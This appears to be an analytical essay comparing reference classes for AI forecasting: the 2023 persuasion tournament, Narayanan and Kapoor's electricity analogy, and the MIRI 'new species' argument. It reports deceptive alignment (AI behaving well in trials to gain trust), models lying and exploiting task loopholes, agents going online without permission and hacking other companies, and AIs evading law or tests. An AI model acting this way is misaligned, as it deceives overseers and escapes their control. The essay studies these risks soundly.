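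A reference class can decide which outcome a forecaster thinks needs a special explanation. Someone who thinks of AI as the latest of many inventions expects humanity to survive it as it survived the others, unless there is a special reason for extinction, while someone who thinks of AI as a more capable species remembers that the mammoths died out and wants a special reason to expect survival. Both sides in the study agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

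Blake and a concerned participant called Wesley argued about this on a call. Wesley compared humanity to a driver who keeps accelerating, and for whom not having crashed yet is a poor reason to expect never to crash. Blake replied that a crash was quite possible, but that predicting extinction by 2100 meant predicting a crash on one particular short stretch of road. Blake also doubted that people would invent adequate safeguards in time, and Wesley couldn't see how Blake could believe that and still put the risk so low. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for the many outcomes nobody had thought of. "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley asked, since most of those outcomes might be bad too.

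Wesley's question is a good one. The natural answer, that people have muddled through before, assumes that AI belongs with earlier inventions. Wesley's alternative was that humans would be absent from most random rearrangements of the universe's atoms. This is no better supported, because the outcome won't be random when people design and train AI systems and companies want to sell them.

Some sceptics accepted comparing AI to a new species but chose different examples. Claire observed that people mostly leave ants alone, and Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. The extinction record partly supports both sides, since humans wiped out most of the largest land mammals but very few of the small ones. Agreeing to treat AI as a new species would therefore not have settled the argument.

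Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants understood one another, because each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. But the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out an important argument from that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed the omission. The sceptics repeated the arguments about fast progress and the difficulty of controlling AI, but not this default assumption, which gave those arguments much of their force.

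Another reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history. Sceptics can point to the historical record, but anyone who expects a break has to explain how it will happen. A third reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records is a bad sign.

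### Agreement over a thousand years

The sides agreed more about the distant future than about this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

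The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people's lives far worse. The medians don't add up exactly, because the middle forecast in each row can come from a different person.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
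| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Nobody has a record of forecasting over such long periods, so the figures are weak evidence about the year 3000. But they suggest that many sceptics were relying on events to move slowly, not on AI to be harmless. A forecaster who used most of history as the reference class would also expect slow change.

### The later check on accuracy

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the institute compared the forecasts with the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

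| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

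The experts thought these results were about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, but still considered each one unlikely. One participant said many superforecasters had suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. Those earlier disappointments proved to be the wrong base rate for predicting what AI could do by 2025.

The outside view still had some success. Across all 38 questions, a simple rule that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change both beat individual forecasters. Both rules benefited from questions about unlikely events and quantities that change slowly, so this does not show that either would have predicted the AI scores. But a forecaster can base an outside view of AI on recent test results instead of decades of broken promises, and the two records support opposite forecasts.

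Across all subjects, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and clean energy, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about clean energy. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

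The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. AI benchmark scores are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but the sides also disagreed about whether AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Superforecasters who were wrong about the pace have a reason to raise their risk estimates, since they were counting on time to adapt. How much they should raise them depends on those other questions, which no benchmark in the tournament addressed.

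The institute now also surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about the pace of AI. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that a "rapid" scenario best described the state of AI in 2030. The institute originally presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and corrected the wording after criticism from readers of *Introducing LEAP*. The two claims differ because an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give no chance to a majority choosing it. In June 2026, experts gave the institute a median date of 2050 for AGI. That date doesn't favor either side of the 2023 study, because both sides expected something similar before 2100.

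### Other explanations

Differences in values probably explain little of the gap in probabilities. The working paper *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, separates moral premises from definitions, facts and causes, and the 2023 participants mostly disagreed about facts and causes. Several sceptics considered their own low estimates alarming. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. When asked in the tournament how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing catastrophes, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Values did affect which futures participants considered bad, since some didn't mind the idea of AI replacing humans as the main force in the world.

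Unequal knowledge of AI is a more plausible explanation. Some sceptics admitted that technical questions were outside their expertise, and the tournament's experts predicted AI progress better. But two of the sceptics were domain experts, and the others had spent weeks on the arguments and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried discussion that long, and the discussion that took place mostly gave participants new arguments rather than new observations of AI.

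Selection explains the size of the gap in 2023, because the researchers chose people who disagreed. It may also explain part of the gap in the tournament. About 42% of the experts there had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity. People who already fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and they then spend their time with colleagues who share the fear and the comparisons that support it. A study that recruits them afterwards can't show whether thinking of AI as a new species made them worried or they adopted the comparison because they were already worried. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign comparisons to people at random and see whether their forecasts changed.

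## AI as Normal Technology: the comparison with electricity

The sceptics in the 2023 study expected AI to change the world slowly because most technologies have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based their account of AI on that expectation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species".

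The word "normal" could mislead readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change most people's work. They call it normal because they think this will take decades and that people will decide how it happens, as they did with electric power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional.

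"AI as Normal Technology" openly bases its forecast on the assumption that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for the usual patterns of adoption to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. It attaches no probabilities to the forecast and describes it only as the median outcome.

### How factories switched to electric power

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, partly by whether it makes research more productive in the industries that use it. This helps explain why the benefits come late. A better motor was worth little to a factory owner until someone had designed the machines, buildings and jobs to go with it.

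In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why productivity had barely grown in the 1980s even though computers were spreading fast. The economist Robert Solow had joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Electricity had been a similar disappointment a century earlier, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

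The light bulb dates from 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. According to David's figures, repeated in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric light had reached only 3% of homes by 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Devine (1983) puts steam's share of that power at around 80% in 1900. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920. In 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors supplied about 78% of the power.

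Even the factory owners who switched to electricity early gained little at first, because their factories were designed for steam. History News Network describes how one huge engine drove an entire production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor still had the belts and the floors. The real gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work, which also meant hiring and training people differently. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the jump in US manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, when this new kind of factory spread.

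Electricity took time to raise output because factories had to switch to it and redesign their work around it. Suppose a redesigned electric factory produced 20% more than a steam-powered one. If such factories had 5% of the industry's capacity, total output would be only 1% higher, and at 78% it would be about 16% higher. Much of the wait was for factories to switch. AI avoids most of that delay because anyone with a phone can open a new chatbot on the day of its release. Work must still be redesigned around AI, but electricity's forty years are a poor guide to how long that will take.

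Other technologies don't settle how long the lag lasts either. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 15 years after personal computers reached offices but more than 40 years after companies began selling computers. The date for AI also depends on the starting point, since a forty-year lag would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT but would have ended in 1996 if counted from the Dartmouth workshop.

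### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument rests on separating the invention of better AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products into actual use. Narayanan laid out the stages in slides for a World Bank talk, roughly as follows:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
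| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety worries |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

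A jump in the first row does not remove the obstacles in the other rows. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, the obstacles to adoption can last for decades. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime, and most still ran on old, simple statistical methods. A tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals shows why such caution is reasonable. It was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in internal tests but later missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already recognized.

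Experience in the real world also accumulates slowly. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because they practiced on public roads, where mistakes can hurt people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate how quickly AI has been adopted. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, a much faster start than the personal computer's. But they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers who produced these figures estimated that this use would raise labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. That implies a large gain of 25% for each hour of use, but a small overall gain because people used AI for so few hours.

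"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that work will change as machines take over parts of it. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value, and people move to tasks that machines still can't do. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, gives radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and doesn't attribute the expected growth to anything radiologists do better than AI.

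### Control by ordinary means

The safety argument starts from the claim that people today are far more powerful than their prehistoric ancestors, despite having much the same brains, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people working with AI will keep up with AI in most tasks that matter, with exceptions such as chess, where speed of calculation is decisive. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so they propose keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

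Many of the tools for controlling AI already exist. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, and monitors can watch it afterwards. Engineers can add automatic cut-offs and give each program access only to the files it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them. They predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of most jobs, as supervising machines did in factories.

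"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that markets will help make AI safer, citing self-driving cars. Waymo, which had the strongest safety record of four leading companies, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. The paper also gives social media as a case in which markets did not help. The cause of a car crash is fairly easy to trace, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and regulators were slow to act. A forecaster who compares AI with self-driving cars will therefore be more hopeful than one who compares it with social media, even though both cars and social media are normal technologies.

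*AI as Normal Technology* answers the fear of runaway AI by appealing to low-stakes trials. If a robot asked to get paperclips from the store as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important.

Trials work well against a system that misbehaves openly, but much less well against one that behaves during trials and stops once it has enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, replies that ordinary computer security assumes you know which programs you can trust. An intelligence agency can't assume it knows which of its staff are loyal, so it puts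 great effort into finding out.

The critics have the stronger argument in this exchange. Good behavior on low-stakes tasks doesn't show that an AI system can be trusted with high-stakes ones, because the system may be behaving well in order to gain that trust, as a dishonest employee might until he is given the keys to the safe. The comparison with electricity doesn't help here, because electric motors don't change how they run during an inspection in order to be used more widely.

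### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies limit who can obtain a dangerous capability, for example by licensing AI developers or banning the release of model weights. Resilience policies help society withstand and recover from harm, wherever it starts.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password, to show the limits of training AI models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse either blocks honest users or fails to stop dishonest ones. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who wrote the email. For biological weapons, the paper recommends concentrating on the companies that sell the materials.

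"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation would fail and cause harm. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and training them keeps getting cheaper. If regulation left only a few companies building models, much of the economy would depend on the same few models and share their flaws, just as Windows computers in the 2000s shared vulnerabilities that worms exploited.

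Most of the resilience program would be useful whatever AI turns out to resemble. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a healthy free press. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which is about the automation of AI research, also recommends resilience, along with extending the US lead over China. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favor spreading powerful AI widely, including through open models, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They don't think compromise can remove this conflict, because control over AI would have to be concentrated to defend against a superintelligence but dispersed to defend against its owners.

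The choice of comparison affects policy most on the question of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would not base that policy on probabilities, because for AI risk "there is no useful reference class". Yet their essay forecasts AI's economic effects from electricity and the internet. The two positions are compatible, since history contains several technologies that spread slowly and none that wiped out humanity, but the comparison supports only the economic half of the essay.

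The AI Futures Project objects that doubt about the size of a risk is no reason to act as if the risk were zero. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases, while the other, which he called base-raters, expected the worst scenarios not to happen because the world seldom changes quickly. The base-raters were using the wrong reference class when they could have used past pandemics.

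### From slow effects to human control

If AI's effects arrive gradually, that does not show that AI is like earlier technologies or that people will stay in control of it. Many readers take "AI as Normal Technology" to argue from each of these claims to the next. Slow adoption may reflect the habits of hospitals and law firms more than anything about AI, and the same hospitals would probably be slow to adopt a machine that was nothing like electricity. Gradual change does not guarantee control either. A company can hand decisions to software one at a time for twenty years and end up with nobody on its staff who can run the company.

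Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend this chain. They explain in the guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument depends on slow adoption, while the safety argument depends on the claim that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. But they put both arguments under one title, which makes it easy for readers to mistake evidence about jobs for support for the safety argument.

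Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, objects to the word "normal" in the title. In *2023*, a 2026 essay about the views he formed in 2023, he argues that no general-purpose technology is normal, because each one changed human life in its own way. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree, and that they are mainly arguing against the idea of AI as a new species or a nuclear bomb, which he also rejects.

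Ball rejects a sudden takeover for reasons unrelated to electricity. He expects machines more intelligent than people, probably within ten years, but thinks that intelligence can't replace experiments or knowledge that nobody has written down. He imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain. No amount of intelligence would reveal exactly where its rivers will run in fifty years, because the only way to find out is to wait. Taking over the world would involve many steps whose outcomes also can't be worked out in advance. This inside-view argument is a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover than the history of factories. Ball still thinks misuse could be catastrophic.

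A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, raises a different problem with the word "normal". Narayanan seems to expect AI to gradually become able to do much of what people do. The post compares such machines to C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, and argues that a world full of them would not be normal even if they were perfectly safe.

### The contrast with AI 2027

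Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had, by coincidence, published AI 2027 two weeks before the essay came out. In this scenario, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group expected this self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years.

The group thinks that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, so slow adoption by a cautious hospital matters little. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have strong reasons to use their newest models at once, few regulations to stop them, and staff with the skills to do it.

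It also disputes the evidence from self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may show only how inefficiently AI learned from experience at the time. If AI learns more efficiently, the delay shrinks. It also denies that its forecast needs a sudden jump, because exponential progress can be smooth and still too fast to cope with.

The two camps cite very different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The questions differ, and neither figure shows how often the doctors followed the advice.

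Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. Even with a better model, people would still have to wait for drug trials and changes in the law. They add in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and they say elsewhere that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong.

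In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement, organised by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that researchers had not solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies secretly automating their research. Much of the dispute over comparisons is therefore about when such an AGI will arrive. An official could accept electricity as the right comparison for today's AI and still need a plan for when that changes.

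### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the thesis about AI's economic effects but not about its dangers. In May 2026 he wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the economy still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and wages were rising. But he concluded that AI's dangers are not normal, because new abilities emerge that even its developers don't foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that the government considers too dangerous.

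Kapoor and Narayanan answered the same month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026). They count a government intervention as more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
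- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention with all three needs a very strong justification. By this test, voluntary safety evaluations before release are mild and US controls on chip exports are modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models anyone may publish would be extreme. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would achieve much, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

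"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that its economic argument does not cover misuse. An insurance company has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before it gets much out of AI, but an attacker can use it without those delays. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, so it needs a separate argument.

"AI as Normal Technology" offers an argument from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and security improved. The paper acknowledges that security was worse in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds managed to bring down major websites.

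Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of diffusion weakens this reassurance. A hospital that wants to defend itself with AI has to find the money, train people and replace old equipment. These steps make adoption slow, and the attacker skips them. Slow diffusion may therefore protect a hospital clerk's job while leaving the hospital's records exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk, and they want governments to pay for their defense. They also concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate, and that it has taken little concrete action on resilience.

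Restricting a model for a few months could give those defenders time to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it might help in the short run. Their practical disagreement with Thompson may therefore be smaller than it seems from the argument over "normal". It depends on whether governments would use the extra months and whether they would give up their emergency powers afterwards.

### Adoption by late 2026

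By late 2026 AI had spread widely but not deeply. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses used AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

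This is a fast start compared with electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power sixteen years after a factory first used one. But a business counts as using AI even if only one employee uses it to draft letters, so the two figures measure very different things. The flat profit figure is closer to what David would have looked for, and it fits his account of firms that have the new technology but haven't yet reorganised around it.

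AI's capabilities improved much faster over the same period. Two examples are the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this widening gap between what AI can do and what most firms do with it. The gap is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's view, though, because that group expected the decisive adoption to happen inside AI companies. METR's guess that AI itself caused most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that at least one AI company has already reorganised around AI.

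Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that doesn't depend on adoption. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a spring 2025 comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a statistical tie.

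A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but another year of similar progress probably would. Narayanan and Kapoor could still defend it, because they expect people to forecast better too as they learn from AI and use it. But if the human team can consult the same models it is competing against, it should never fall far behind, and the prediction would be nearly impossible to disprove. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the team can use.

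## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the comparison with a new species

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay partly to oppose the idea of AI as a separate species. Five months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the best-known version of that idea, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop companies from trying to build it. In *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call smarter-than-human AIs "in effect, a totally new species of intelligent life on Earth".

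Yudkowsky and Soares use the new species as an analogy. They rest most of their case for disaster on claims about how companies train AI, and they don't infer it from the number of animals that have gone extinct. Yudkowsky has objected to reference classes since 2005, and in the supplement he and Soares advise readers to analyze each technology on its own terms.

### From gorillas to a second species

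The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he warned that the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never switched humanity off. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligence would.

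Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named this the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he divided it into four claims, the last four in this table. The table's first claim is an assumption about animals that AI Impacts states explicitly.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Humans control the fate of other animals mainly because humans are more intelligent | The comparison with species |
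| People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans | Progress in AI |
| Those AIs will pursue large-scale goals by themselves | How AI training works |
| Their goals will conflict with ours | How AI training works, with evolution as an illustration |
| They will gain control of humanity's future | The comparison, plus assumptions about how people use AI and cooperate |

Ngo was most confident that people would build such AIs and least confident that the AIs would pursue large-scale goals. In his conclusion, he worried that he had relied too much on human psychology. Humans succeeded because they had a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence. We can't learn from the comparison with gorillas whether an AI would have that drive.

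MIRI's researchers try to fill this gap with facts about training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers don't write an AI's goals into its code. An automated process adjusts billions of weights until the AI performs well, and nobody can set a goal by hand or say with confidence why the AI made a particular choice. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

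*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and by July were hacking other companies. These incidents are much better evidence about AI's behavior than the fate of the mammoths. But they don't show that an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and for that step the argument still relies heavily on the comparison with a new species.

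Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, put numbers on a similar argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability to each of six steps by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had already happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outdoes the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
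| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that merely looks good enough to use | 40% |
| Some AI in use seeks power and does enormous damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The species comparison bears most directly on the fifth step. Someone who found it completely convincing might raise that step from 40% to 95%, but the total would rise only to 12%. Raising the third step, which is about training, to 95% as well gives 29%. A reader has to be nearly sure of every step to get close to the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, and the comparison is irrelevant to most of the steps.

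Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares AI with a population of evolving creatures. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), he argues that natural selection applies to anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates because of those traits. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

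Hendrycks calls the AIs that win out selfish, even if they have no selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because people then lose some control. If he is right, one careful company can't make AI safe, since less careful companies will outcompete it. But customers, courts and regulators also affect which AIs spread. Hendrycks accepts this and proposes regulation and institutions that reward cooperation, so his comparison with evolution doesn't by itself imply that humans will lose.

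### Capability instead of adoption

A new species can cause harm without anyone adopting it, as humans did to mammoths. A forecaster who compares AI to a new species therefore watches what the most capable AI can do, while one who compares it to electricity watches how many firms have reorganised around it. On the species view, the decisive moment could come when a superintelligence is running in a single data center, before any hospital has bought it.

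The comparison gives no date, and taken literally it suggests a slow process, because humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to act faster because computers run much faster than brains and because AI will eventually improve itself. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, uses the board game Go as an example. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, so progress may be slower in fields that need slow experiments. The researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

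Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to derive a date from biology. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, and then when someone could afford it. Her lowest estimate assumed that training would take as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, covered all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training neural networks about as complex as the brain. Her median date was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she had started to consider a lower threshold, AI that could speed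 up AI research.

Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021, calling it "the trick that never works" in the title of an essay. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers run on 20 watts. He saw no more reason to match brains and computers on computation than on power, because they use their operations so differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky admitted that his own behavior implied a median date for AGI well before 2050.

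The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has already passed the low end of Cotra's range without starting a new industrial revolution. It took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times her figure for a human upbringing. Her broader method allowed for this, but its lowest and highest estimates were 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast depended mostly on how she weighted them.

Recent forecasts rely much more on AI's own record. In November 2026, Jurkovic suggested in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, if nobody intervenes to slow it down. His main evidence was METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. He doesn't compare AI to a new species, but he relies on a measure of the same thing that Yudkowsky and Soares tell people to watch.

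### How far AI resembles a species

An obvious difference between AI and *Homo sapiens* is that people build AI. Carlsmith raises this objection himself, noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of what shapes an AI. That makes AI seem more like a domesticated animal than a rival. Wolves can be dangerous, but over many generations people bred sheepdogs from them by selecting the animals that behaved.

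Bostrom answered the comparison with domestication in a fable, which *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* retells. Some sparrows set out to find an owl chick and train it as their servant. Bostrom doesn't reveal how the story ends, but few readers would expect it to end well for the sparrows. Dog breeders had advantages that AI developers may lack. They were always cleverer than their dogs, had thousands of years to correct mistakes, and never faced wolves that pretended to be tame to gain their trust. Domestication is a reasonable model for AI that people can still test and correct, but it becomes a worse one as AI gets better at recognising tests.

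AI Impacts adds two examples to Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. Elephants don't seem to dominate moths, and a calculator does sums better than any human but has no power over us. Humans may dominate other animals mainly by storing knowledge and passing it on. An uneducated person alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee.

These examples offer limited reassurance about AI. Language models start with a great deal of human culture because they learn from much of what people have written, and AIs can copy themselves and share information far more easily than people can. If culture is what made humans powerful, forecasters should pay less attention to how AI does on intelligence tests and more to whether groups of AIs can acquire resources and act together.

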